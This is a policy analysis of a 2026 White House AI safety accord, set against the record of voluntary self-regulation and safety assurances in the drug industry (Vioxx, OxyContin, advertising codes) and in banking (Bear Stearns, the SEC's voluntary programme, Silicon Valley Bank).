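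In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies objects to the wording because the signatories only "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place. Nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because the accord ends with the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that never hired an auditor would clearly have broken its word, though one that hired an auditor for a superficial review might not have.

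The accord does little to correct the problems that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. They recommended precise promises, suited to each kind of company, with evidence the public could check. The accord applies the same four layers to Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, as to Anthropic. The layers leave out the public reports that were part of the 2023 commitments, and the auditors report to the company's own board. Representative Ro Khanna wants them to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The accord does improve on the 2023 commitments by asking an outsider to assess the company's controls as well as its models.

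It originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the government's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
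| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year, journalists can ask each company for its auditor's name and a copy of its plan. The last item is weaker than the others, because a company can aim to hold a meeting without holding it. The White House statement quoted by CNA also uses the words "will aim" for the committee meeting.

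The audit itself has no deadline. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would judge it against, and the board committee may meet before the auditor has found anything. Even the most limited kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe usually takes a few weeks, and one that could detect deliberate concealment takes years. At the January meetings, the committees will therefore probably review the companies' plans and the companies' own accounts of their controls.

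None of the deadlines had passed by 6 December, but OpenAI and Anthropic had said soon after the signing that they were arranging outside assessments. The task force also has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) dates that creation to 4 October, so the report is due around 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline and probably too soon for the results of a thorough audit.

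## Drug companies: safety claims, industry codes and lobbying

The White House accord asks AI companies to develop standards together and check their own compliance. British drug companies have done something similar with their advertising since October 1958, when their trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), agreed its first code of practice. Researchers have since counted how often companies break such codes. Lawsuits have revealed what two American companies knew while telling doctors their drugs were safe.

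### Who polices drug advertising

Advertisements and sales visits must be consistent with a drug's approved label, but countries differ in who checks this. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks, and prosecutors can take companies to court. In much of Europe, and in Canada and Australia, regulators leave most of the checking to bodies that the industry set up or helps to run.

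*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) explains how two of these systems work. In Britain anyone can complain to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which the ABPI established in 1993. A company with a complaint about a rival must first try to settle it with the rival. A panel of the authority's officials rules on complaints, and companies can appeal to a board, which then had eight members representing industry and eight representing other interests. A company that has broken the code promises to stop and pays a charge, which was then about €3,600 for each point it lost. In serious cases the authority can also order an audit or a public reprimand, and the ABPI can suspend the company.

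In Sweden, a doctor appointed by the trade association does the work of the British panel. Charges usually ranged from about €4,500 for a simple offence to €15,800 for a serious one. Both countries' rules required these bodies to look for violations themselves as well as respond to complaints. Swedish companies had to submit their advertisements for this purpose, but British companies had to do so only on request.

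### How often companies broke their own codes

Zetterqvist and colleagues collected every complaint and ruling in the two countries from 2004 to 2012:

| | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in which a company broke the code | 597 | 536 |
| Cases the body judged particularly serious | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from the body's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
| Complaints from health professionals | 370 | 68 |
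| Average charges per year, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

Most violations in both countries involved misleading claims. Seven companies committed more than ten serious violations each. A quarter of the serious British cases involved a company breaking a promise it had made after an earlier ruling.

Sweden and Britain found similar numbers of violations in different ways. The Swedish examiner read advertisements and therefore mostly caught misleading text. British complaints came largely from doctors and other individuals, including 45 from current or former industry employees. They exposed more misconduct by sales representatives and more improper gifts and hospitality. None of Sweden's serious cases involved gifts or hospitality. Swedish companies may have behaved better in this respect, but an examiner cannot detect gifts or hospitality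 by reading advertisements.

The number of violations fell in both countries over the period, but in Sweden this does not necessarily mean that the codes were working, because companies also submitted less advertising. They submitted 41 percent less in 2012 than in 2004, while violations fell by only 23 percent, so violations per submitted item rose by about 30 percent.

An earlier study, Zetterqvist and Mulinari's *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* (2013), came closer to measuring the share of advertisements that broke the code. It compared the 722 antidepressant advertisements in Sweden's main medical journal from 1994 to 2003 with the industry bodies' rulings, and found that 247, or 34 percent, had broken the code. Only 23 rulings covered all 247, because companies printed the same advertisement many times. The ruling against a false claim came an average of 15 weeks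 after the claim was first printed, and in a quarter of cases it took at least 47 weeks.

The true share may have been higher than 34 percent, because the industry bodies let some doubtful claims through. In the trials that companies had submitted to the Swedish regulator, an average of 48 percent of patients responded to an antidepressant and 32 percent to a placebo. The highest response rate for any drug in any trial was about 68 percent. Zetterqvist and Mulinari therefore considered claims of 70 percent or more misleading, but found that the bodies had repeatedly failed to challenge them.

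Companies paid about €108,000 in fines for these advertisements over the ten years, or 0.009 percent of antidepressant sales. The fines made each offending advertisement about 11 percent more expensive, so a misleading one was still worth printing if it brought in enough extra sales to cover the higher price. Better detection alone would have changed little, since a company could pay the fine every time and still make money.

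### Few complaints in Canada, many in Britain

Canada shows why a small number of violations is poor evidence of good behaviour. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* (Lexchin, 2023) compared two Canadian codes from 2012 to 2021. Innovative Medicines Canada, the industry lobby group that runs one of them, reported six complaints up to 2018, upheld none, and published no figures after that.

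The other code belongs to a board that includes medical, consumer and industry groups and checks advertisements before companies use them. The industry created it in 1975, after the health minister threatened government action. It upheld 81 of the 114 allegations in about 40 complaints. Doctors have little reason to complain to the lobby group if it never upholds a complaint, so the absence of upheld complaints is better evidence that its code is weak than that companies behave well.

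Competitors made 40 of the 47 complaints that Lexchin counted under the two codes, and none came from inside a company. He suggests that the codes mainly stop companies from gaining an unfair advantage over each other. Competitors are useful watchdogs because they know the science and lose sales when a rival exaggerates. But they have no reason to object to practices that benefit them all, such as paying for doctors' travel. In 2018, when the Canadian government asked opioid makers to stop promoting their drugs, Innovative Medicines Canada replied that meals and travel expenses did not count as advertising.

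British companies have continued to break their code. Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski (2024), in *Patterns of company misconduct, recidivism, and complaint resolution delays*, examined 1,776 complaints from 2004 to 2021. The authority ruled against companies in more than 1,100 cases, involving 159 companies, and judged a fifth of the cases severe, according to the University of Bath. Severe rulings rose from about 11 a year before 2019 to between 23 and 30 a year from 2019 to 2021. Twenty companies broke the code in at least half of the 18 years.

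The authority also became much slower at handling complaints. *Delays in dealing with complaints against drug companies are growing, BMJ finds* (Boytchev, Mulinari and Ozieranski, 2024) reported that the average case took 11.8 weeks in 2004 and 38.4 weeks in 2021. The authority's director blamed a growing number of complicated complaints. Britain's drug regulator is supposed to step in if self-regulation fails, but it told the reporters that it had no set criteria for deciding when that had happened.

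In March 2023 the ABPI suspended the Danish company Novo Nordisk for two years over its promotion of the weight-loss drug Saxenda. Novo Nordisk had sponsored courses for health professionals without making its involvement clear, and had played down the drug's side effects. The company lost its place in the association's working groups but could still sell all its drugs. Two royal colleges, the professional bodies for physicians and family doctors, then ended their partnerships with it. Mulinari and Ozieranski (2023) argued in the BMJ that more medical organisations should respond this way, because self-regulation depends on companies caring about their reputations. Britain's National Health Service nevertheless let Novo Nordisk fund obesity clinics.

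### The industry's reply

The ABPI called the 2015 study "simply proof" that self-regulation works, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies often violate drug advertising codes, study finds*. The European trade association likewise argued that the rulings show the system finding misconduct, and noted that the researchers had counted violations but not all the advertisements that followed the rules. The British regulator added that the study was possible only because the UK and Sweden publish so much.

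The industry is right that a high count can indicate good detection. *Self-regulation of UK's pharmaceutical industry* (Ozieranski, Mulinari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British authority received 149 complaints in 2023, while its German counterpart received 22, even though Germany is a larger market. Mulinari and colleagues compared 30 European industry bodies and concluded that the British one was better than most at spotting possible violations. They took this as a sign that other countries were missing a lot of misconduct.

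The industry presents the codes as a way to make companies behave well, not only to find violations, yet the same companies kept breaking them. Large companies that publish thousands of advertisements can be expected to break the codes more than once, so it is fair to object that the 2015 study did not count lawful advertisements. That objection does not apply to the Swedish antidepressant study, which counted every advertisement and found that a third broke the code.

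### Vioxx

In 1999 the American company Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In March 2000 Merck announced the results of VIGOR, a trial with more than 8,000 patients. Those on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck acknowledged the difference but said that naproxen protected the heart, which would mean that Vioxx did no harm. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them.

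Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, was less sure in private. California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks* quotes a 2000 email in which he wrote that the heart problems "are clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked. He also wanted more data before presenting the results. One email does not show what Merck believed over the next four years, and Scolnick may have changed his mind.

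The instructions to Merck's sales staff are stronger evidence. In 2004 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the company for its marketing records and received more than 20,000 pages. Waxman (2005), in *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*, summarised them for the committee's Democratic members. A month after the VIGOR results, Merck gave its representatives a "Cardiovascular Card" to show to doctors who asked about heart attacks. It gave these rates of death from heart attacks and strokes:

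| Vioxx | Older painkillers | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The card made Vioxx look eight times safer than older painkillers. It left out VIGOR and instead pooled earlier trials that Merck had designed to test pain relief. Fewer than 300 patients in those trials had taken the VIGOR dose for more than six months, compared with about 4,000 in VIGOR itself. An FDA reviewer told Waxman's staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors such a comparison.

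In February 2001 the FDA's outside advisers voted that doctors should be told about the VIGOR results. The next day Merck instructed its representatives not to bring them up. If a doctor asked, they were to say they could not discuss the study because it was not on the label. Waxman points out that the rules did allow companies to discuss evidence of danger that was not on the label. At the time, Merck was also resisting the FDA's attempts to add a warning to the label, according to emails described in Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005).

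In a September 2001 warning letter, the FDA accused Merck of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR, as quoted in BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001). Heart specialists were still divided about the risk. The Vioxx label did not mention the findings until April 2002, when it described their significance as unknown. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial also showed more heart attacks and strokes. The company's research president called the increase "unexpected".

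In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of two trials in Alzheimer's patients showed significantly more deaths among those on Vioxx. The review article *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that the company did not promptly publish this analysis or give it to the FDA. Merck denied wrongdoing. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) wrote on the company's behalf that its marketing had been balanced and accurate.

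In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million and plead guilty to promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, according to a U.S. Department of Justice press release. A civil settlement covered the allegations that Merck made false statements about the drug's heart safety. The case against Merck's safety messaging therefore rests mainly on the documents, not on a criminal conviction.

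### OxyContin

Purdue Pharma introduced the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Its tablets release the drug slowly, and the FDA-approved label said that slow absorption was believed to make abuse less likely. Purdue had no clinical trial to support this. FDA approval of the label therefore failed to guard against an unsupported claim, and sales staff could cite the approved wording. The FDA removed the statement in 2001.

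In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, a federal crime. It admitted that employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Some had told doctors that drug users would find it hard to extract the active ingredient for injection, although Purdue's own study had shown that they could extract about 68 percent of it from a tablet. The company and three executives paid more than $600 million.

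How early Purdue knew about widespread abuse is disputed. Its executives told Congress that they learned of it in 2000. In 2018 the New York Times reported that federal prosecutors had concluded, in a confidential 2006 memo, that the company knew of significant abuse soon after the drug's launch. Settling a case can compensate the public for a false claim but keep the evidence hidden. No jury heard the prosecutors' evidence because the 2007 case ended in a plea deal. Kentucky settled its own lawsuit against Purdue in 2015, and the records stayed sealed until the medical news site STAT won a court fight to open them in 2019.

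For five years after the 2007 conviction, a federal agency monitored whether Purdue was keeping its promises to behave better. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty again, and admitted that from 2007 onwards, including while it was being monitored, it had misled another agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), about its programme for keeping opioids off the illegal market.

### Money and a weaker rule on opioids

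The drug industry has spent far more on lobbying than AI companies have. Olivier Wouters, a health policy researcher, added up officially reported spending for *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry in the United States* (2020). From 1999 to 2018, the industry spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying, or about $233 million a year, more than any other industry. It also gave $414 million to federal candidates, parties and political groups, and $877 million to state candidates and campaigns. Its state contributions jumped in years when voters were deciding on drug prices.

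Spending has grown since then. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying reports, put the industry's federal lobbying total for 2024 at more than $380 million, about ten times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026. Much of the drug industry's lobbying concerns prices and patents, so the totals are a poor measure of how hard drug companies fight safety rules.

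A 2016 law shows more directly how the industry can weaken enforcement. The DEA could immediately stop a company from shipping opioids if it saw an imminent danger to the public. Drug distributors complained that the agency used this power unpredictably and treated them as criminals when they could have fixed the problem. They lobbied for the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which required the agency to show a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat". An immediate threat is hard to prove when a distributor ships too many pills to a small town, because the danger builds up over months.

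Congress passed the bill without a recorded vote against it, after the DEA had stopped opposing the final version. Few people outside the industry and the agency noticed until the Washington Post and the television programme 60 Minutes investigated in 2017. The law cannot explain all of the decline in enforcement, because the DEA was already issuing far fewer of these orders before 2016.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

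Drug companies have also kept an important promise under pressure. In September 2020 President Trump was suggesting that a Covid-19 vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and many Americans feared that the FDA would approve one too soon. On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after large final-stage trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective.

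Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November and Moderna on 30 November, both with results from such trials. Pfizer had planned to look at its results after only 32 participants had fallen ill. It dropped that plan after talks with the FDA, and 94 had fallen ill by the time it did its first analysis. It announced the results after the election.

Several things made the pledge easy to keep. It mostly repeated what the FDA already expected. In October the agency asked for at least two months of safety data on half of the participants, which made an application before the election practically impossible. A company that applied early would probably have been publicly refused and gained nothing. Outsiders could also check the promise, because an application is a single public event and the trial results had to go to the regulator.

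The companies also had commercial reasons to wait. A vaccine is worth little if people are afraid to take it, and governments had already ordered hundreds of millions of doses. Because nine competitors signed together, none of them had to fear that another signatory would get to market first by cutting its trial short. They also had to keep the promise for only a few months. A promise to pause AI development has almost none of these advantages. The pause could become more expensive every month, rivals might not sign, and there would be no regulator to reject a model released too early.

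The pledge may still have had some effect of its own, because it made it harder for any company to give in if politicians pressed the FDA to lower its standards. Early approval was a real danger, since Russia had approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the final-stage trial.

### How outsiders discovered false claims

Regulators could challenge Merck's claims fairly quickly because the company had to give them its trial data. FDA scientists could tell from the trial data alone that the Cardiovascular Card was misleading, because they had the VIGOR results and could see that the older trials were too small to settle the drug's cardiovascular risk. Outside cardiologists also reanalysed VIGOR and published a warning in August 2001. The system worked less well when Merck held back information, as it did with the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials.

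It took much longer to find out what executives had known. Scolnick wrote his email in 2000, and jurors saw internal messages about Vioxx in 2005, after the drug had left the market. Lawsuits eventually produced about 20 million pages of Merck documents, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. Some of the best-known people to read them were not impartial. Harlan Krumholz and his co-authors on the 2007 BMJ article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* had worked on the litigation for the plaintiffs, and a reply compared their article to a plaintiff lawyer's opening statement. Merck's bulletins to its sales staff matter more than anyone's summary because they show the company's exact words.

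Insiders exposed many of the marketing campaigns that never appeared in an advertisement. Under the US False Claims Act, an employee who reports that a company has cheated a government health programme can receive a share of the money recovered. Mulinari and his colleagues reviewed 74 British cases of drugs being promoted for unapproved uses and concluded that the industry-run system was worse than the American one at uncovering complicated campaigns, as Medical Xpress (2016) reported. A complaint to the industry body about a brochure leads to a ruling on that brochure alone, while a US prosecutor with a whistleblower can demand the sales plan behind it.

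The British system has come to depend on informants too, but it doesn't reward them. Boytchev and colleagues found that drug companies and health professionals made most of the complaints in 2004. By 2021, most complaints were anonymous. Anonymity protects people who still work in the industry, but it makes it harder for the authority to ask them for more evidence, and the authority has no power to search a company's files.

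## Banks: assurances of soundness, voluntary supervision and lobbying

A bank's assurances can affect how safe the bank is, whereas Merck's assurances about Vioxx did not change what the drug did to the heart. On 12 March 2008 Alan Schwartz, the chief executive of the American investment bank Bear Stearns, said on television that the bank saw no pressure on its liquidity, meaning its supply of cash and assets it could sell quickly. Two days later Bear Stearns needed emergency funding from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank. If Schwartz had admitted any doubt, the bank might have run out of cash even sooner.

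### Why a bank can't easily admit to trouble

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 billion. It has $15 billion in cash and $93 billion in loans and bonds, so it can repay everyone if it has time. But if it must sell the loans and bonds quickly, it gets only 85 cents on the dollar. If depositors withdraw $10 billion, the bank can pay them from its cash. If they all withdraw at once instead, it can raise only about $94 billion, and the last in the queue lose about $6 billion. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first, even if the bank is sound. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in 1983.

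Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to run, but in the United States it normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so large business accounts are mostly uninsured.

Healthy and failing banks will both tell depositors that they are sound, so depositors learn little from the statement. Supervisors keep most of their criticisms of banks confidential, partly because publishing them could start a run. The public therefore has to trust supervisors to act on what they find. AI companies have less excuse for secrecy, because admitting that a model is dangerous may lose them customers but doesn't usually make the model more dangerous.

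### Lobbying and risky mortgages before 2008

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) examined whether the mortgage lenders that lobbied most also took the most risk before the financial crisis. The three economists, then at the International Monetary Fund, used federal lobbying reports to separate lobbying on mortgage lending and securitisation (bundling loans and selling them to investors) from lobbying on other subjects. They then linked the lobbying to records of the mortgages each lender had made.

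One measure of a loan's risk is its size relative to the borrower's income. A family that earns $50,000 and borrows $200,000 has a ratio of 4, and will find the payments harder than a family with the same income that borrows $100,000. Between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied more intensively on mortgage issues made loans with higher ratios. Their lending also grew faster, and so did the share of loans they sold to investors.

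In 2008 more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where the lobbying lenders had expanded faster. Igan and colleagues also found that these lenders' shares did worse than expected when Bear Stearns needed rescuing and when Lehman Brothers collapsed, but better than expected when the government announced its bailout. Lobbying lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

Lenders that lobby may differ from other lenders in many ways, so Igan and colleagues tested whether lobbying on subjects unrelated to mortgages went with the same risky lending. Their main findings held up. They also made a comparison based on state laws and used a statistical method meant to isolate differences in lobbying unrelated to a lender's appetite for risk.

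These tests make it less likely that company size or political activity alone explains the pattern, but they don't show the lenders' reasons. Some may have lobbied to keep rules loose so that they could make risky loans, or because they expected the government to rescue them. Others may already have had a risky business and lobbied because new rules threatened it. A lender that believed house prices would keep rising would also have lent freely and opposed rules it considered pointless. The late-payment figures are for areas rather than individual lenders, so some of the bad loans may have come from competitors that copied the lobbying lenders.

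The study is still better evidence than a list of lobbying totals, because it links lobbying on a subject to conduct on the same subject. Nobody has yet done this for AI companies.

### Supervision that investment banks could leave

Before 2008 no American agency had clear legal authority to supervise a large investment bank as a whole. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the parts that traded securities for customers, but the parent company could own many other businesses. The European Union wanted someone to supervise the whole group, and was prepared to do so itself if the Americans did not.

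In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary programme, Consolidated Supervised Entities. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley let the SEC examine their parent companies' finances and risk controls. In return, their European operations avoided EU oversight, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*. They could also use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their trading businesses needed. The White House accord on AI offers companies little they want in return for joining.

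By late September 2008, none of the five banks in the programme was still an independent investment bank. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Fed. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme on 26 September. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the programme had less authority over the banks because they could withdraw at any time.

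Three days earlier, in *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (Cox, 2008), he had told the Senate that giving no agency power over these companies was a costly mistake.

Cox had a reason to blame the programme's design rather than the SEC. The SEC's own inspector general had just criticised its poor oversight of Bear Stearns, according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. SEC staff had noticed warning signs, including the bank's heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the bank reduce the risk. Bear Stearns was also meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed, so the requirements were too weak. Compulsory supervision didn't always prevent failure either. Washington Mutual, a federally regulated savings bank, failed the day before Cox ended the programme.

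His point about withdrawal is still good. A supervisor who orders an expensive change has to consider whether the bank will leave, and may ask for less. Amodei's outside evaluators at Anthropic face the same problem.

### Silicon Valley Bank's request for lighter rules

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required stricter rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, expected to reach that size soon. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, sent a written statement to a Senate committee asking for a threshold of $250 billion. He cited the "low risk profile of our activities and business model", as quoted by The Lever, and praised the bank's risk management. He said that complying with the stricter rules would take money away from lending without reducing risk much. According to Fortune (2023), he also argued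 that SVB did not pose systemic risks, meaning that its failure would not endanger other banks.

Lobbying reports from around that time show that SVB lobbied on a bill that was a forerunner of the law. It spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying over the next three years.

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed wrote a rule that exempted banks like SVB from many requirements and delayed others. SVB got what it asked for, but its influence is impossible to isolate because many other banks wanted the same change and 67 senators voted for the bill.

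The statement was not obviously false in 2015, when SVB was much smaller. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Becker had described the risks of a bank that barely resembled the later one, but the law he wanted would cover both. An AI company that assures legislators its current models are harmless is likewise asking them to trust its later models, and AI models change faster than banks do.

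On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Becker asked clients to stay calm. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to start-ups with the same investors. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

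The government then guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, using an exception for risks to the whole financial system. Officials feared runs on other banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, so Becker's assurance about systemic risk had turned out to be wrong.

### How much the Fed blamed the rule change

In a review published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's managers, its own supervisors and the weaker rules. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review and called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in his covering letter.

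SVB's managers had removed protection against rising interest rates to increase short-term profits. When the bank failed its own liquidity tests, it changed the assumptions behind them. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* adds that the board of directors did not get adequate information about the risks or hold the managers responsible for them.

Supervisors had found many of SVB's problems. When it failed, it had 31 open warnings, three times the average for similar banks. From 2017 to 2021, examiners rated its management satisfactory and its liquidity strong. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower its rating, but the bank failed before they had finished.

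The Fed also calculated how SVB would have fared without the changes of 2018 and 2019:

| | Rules SVB faced | Rules without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets as a share of a month's expected outflows in a crisis, February 2023 | No minimum yet | 83%, against a minimum of 100% |
| Highest-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, end of 2022 | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |

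SVB held about 83 percent of the easily sold assets needed to meet the liquidity minimum, a shortfall of about $14 billion. Another $14 billion would have helped, but it would not have covered the withdrawals. These figures imply that the rule assumed outflows of roughly $80 billion in a month, whereas SVB faced about $140 billion in two days. Even under the old rules, SVB's capital would also have stayed well above the 7 percent minimum, which includes the buffer, because those rules counted losses on only some of its bonds.

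The stricter rules might have done more by changing SVB's behaviour earlier. The Federal Reserve says the bank might have raised more capital or chosen different assets, and SVB's own stress tests might have revealed its particular weaknesses. But the Fed's stress tests in those years assumed falling interest rates, so they could easily have missed the main danger. The review concluded that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient.

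Barr's review also found that staff were slower to press SVB because the Fed's leaders wanted to reduce the burden on banks and demanded more proof from supervisors before they acted. This effect of the policy change is harder to quantify. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* disagreed and gave more weight to inflation and the Fed's interest rate rises than to the 2018 reform.

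In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, announced preliminary findings from a new review by Starling, a consulting firm. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). It attributed their delay in acting to confusion about who could make decisions and to a longstanding culture in which staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain, not to the 2018 changes.

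Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to "rewrite history". She had earlier asked for an investigation into the choice of Starling because of its links to Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 rule. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators also objected to Bowman's role because she had voted for that rule. The Fed hasn't released the full report. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, notes that the first findings mainly assess three earlier government reviews.

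Both reviews found that supervisors saw trouble and hesitated, but they give different reasons. Rosengren and Comati (2026) argue that American supervisors generally act once losses appear rather than when a bank takes the risk, which suggests that the cautious culture could well be older than 2018. But staff who already feared making a mistake would become more hesitant if their leaders also demanded more proof. The rule change is therefore a plausible contributing cause, though the evidence against the managers and the supervisors is stronger.

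SVB's failure suggests that inspection is not enough on its own. The inspectors had access to the bank's files and found the faults, so the chance of detection was high, but no penalty arrived before the bank failed.

### Risk warnings in annual reports

Since 2005 the SEC has required most listed American companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. A lawyer who wants to prevent lawsuits has a reason to include every imaginable risk, which may make the important ones hard to find. Publicly traded AI companies now write such lists too.

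*Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) counted sentences about risk in companies' annual reports. When a company's report contained more of them than the year before, its share price became more volatile and investors traded more. Changes that set a company apart from others in its industry had a weaker effect, which supports the complaint that much of the text is boilerplate.

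The wording of risk sections matters as well as their length. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, used software to count the names, places, dates and amounts in these sections. Investors reacted more strongly to reports that contained more of these details. For example, a report that names a company's largest customers and gives their share of sales is more specific than one that says only "We depend on a few large customers", which could appear in thousands of reports.

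The lists of risks may have become less useful over time. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that investors reacted less to them after the 2008 crisis. One explanation is that companies had begun adding unimportant risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Weak reactions don't prove that a report is empty, because investors may not read it carefully. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) showed this in *Lazy Prices* by comparing each company's reports with its earlier ones. When a company changed the text substantially, its share price barely moved on the report's release, but its returns were lower over the following months. Changes to the risk section were especially informative. It therefore makes sense to compare an AI company's risk list with the previous year's and look for additions.

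SVB's accounts for 2022, published two weeks before the run, gave the market value of its bonds. From this, a careful reader could work out that the bank's unrealised losses exceeded its capital. Most depositors evidently hadn't worked this out, or had assumed that the bank could hold the bonds until they matured.

A more useful number would have been the economic value of equity (EVE), an estimate of how far the value of a bank's assets minus its debts would fall if interest rates rose. *Two years after SVB, EVE transparency remains sluggish* reports that fewer than half of the largest US banks publish this figure, and only three had started since 2023. Banks with bad figures have the most reason to keep them private, so they are the least likely to disclose them voluntarily, even though their depositors most need the information.

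### The fight over capital rules, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, four months after SVB failed, American regulators proposed higher capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The proposal, which bankers called the "Basel III endgame", would have raised the requirements by about 16 percent on average. It would also have made banks of SVB's size count unrealised losses on some of their bonds, as the older rules would have done.

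Banks and their associations campaigned against it with television advertisements and the usual letters and meetings. They said that they already had plenty of capital, and that higher requirements would make mortgages and business loans more expensive. The second argument is partly true, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. But thin capital may also cost the public money when a bank fails. Becker had argued along much the same lines in 2015, when he said that risk was low and warned about the effect on lending.

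In September 2024 Barr outlined a weaker version that would have raised requirements by about 9 percent for the eight largest banks. The regulators never formally proposed it. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, and in 2025 Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took over Barr's supervisory job.

The American Bankers Association and 15 other business groups continued to lobby, issuing a joint statement that called for "common sense adjustments" to the capital rules, the stress tests and the extra requirements for the largest banks, the ABA Banking Journal reports. Bowman said in answer to questions in Congress in December 2025 that regulators had no "preconceived notion about where we'll land", according to National Mortgage News' *In Congress, bank regulators defend Trump agenda*.

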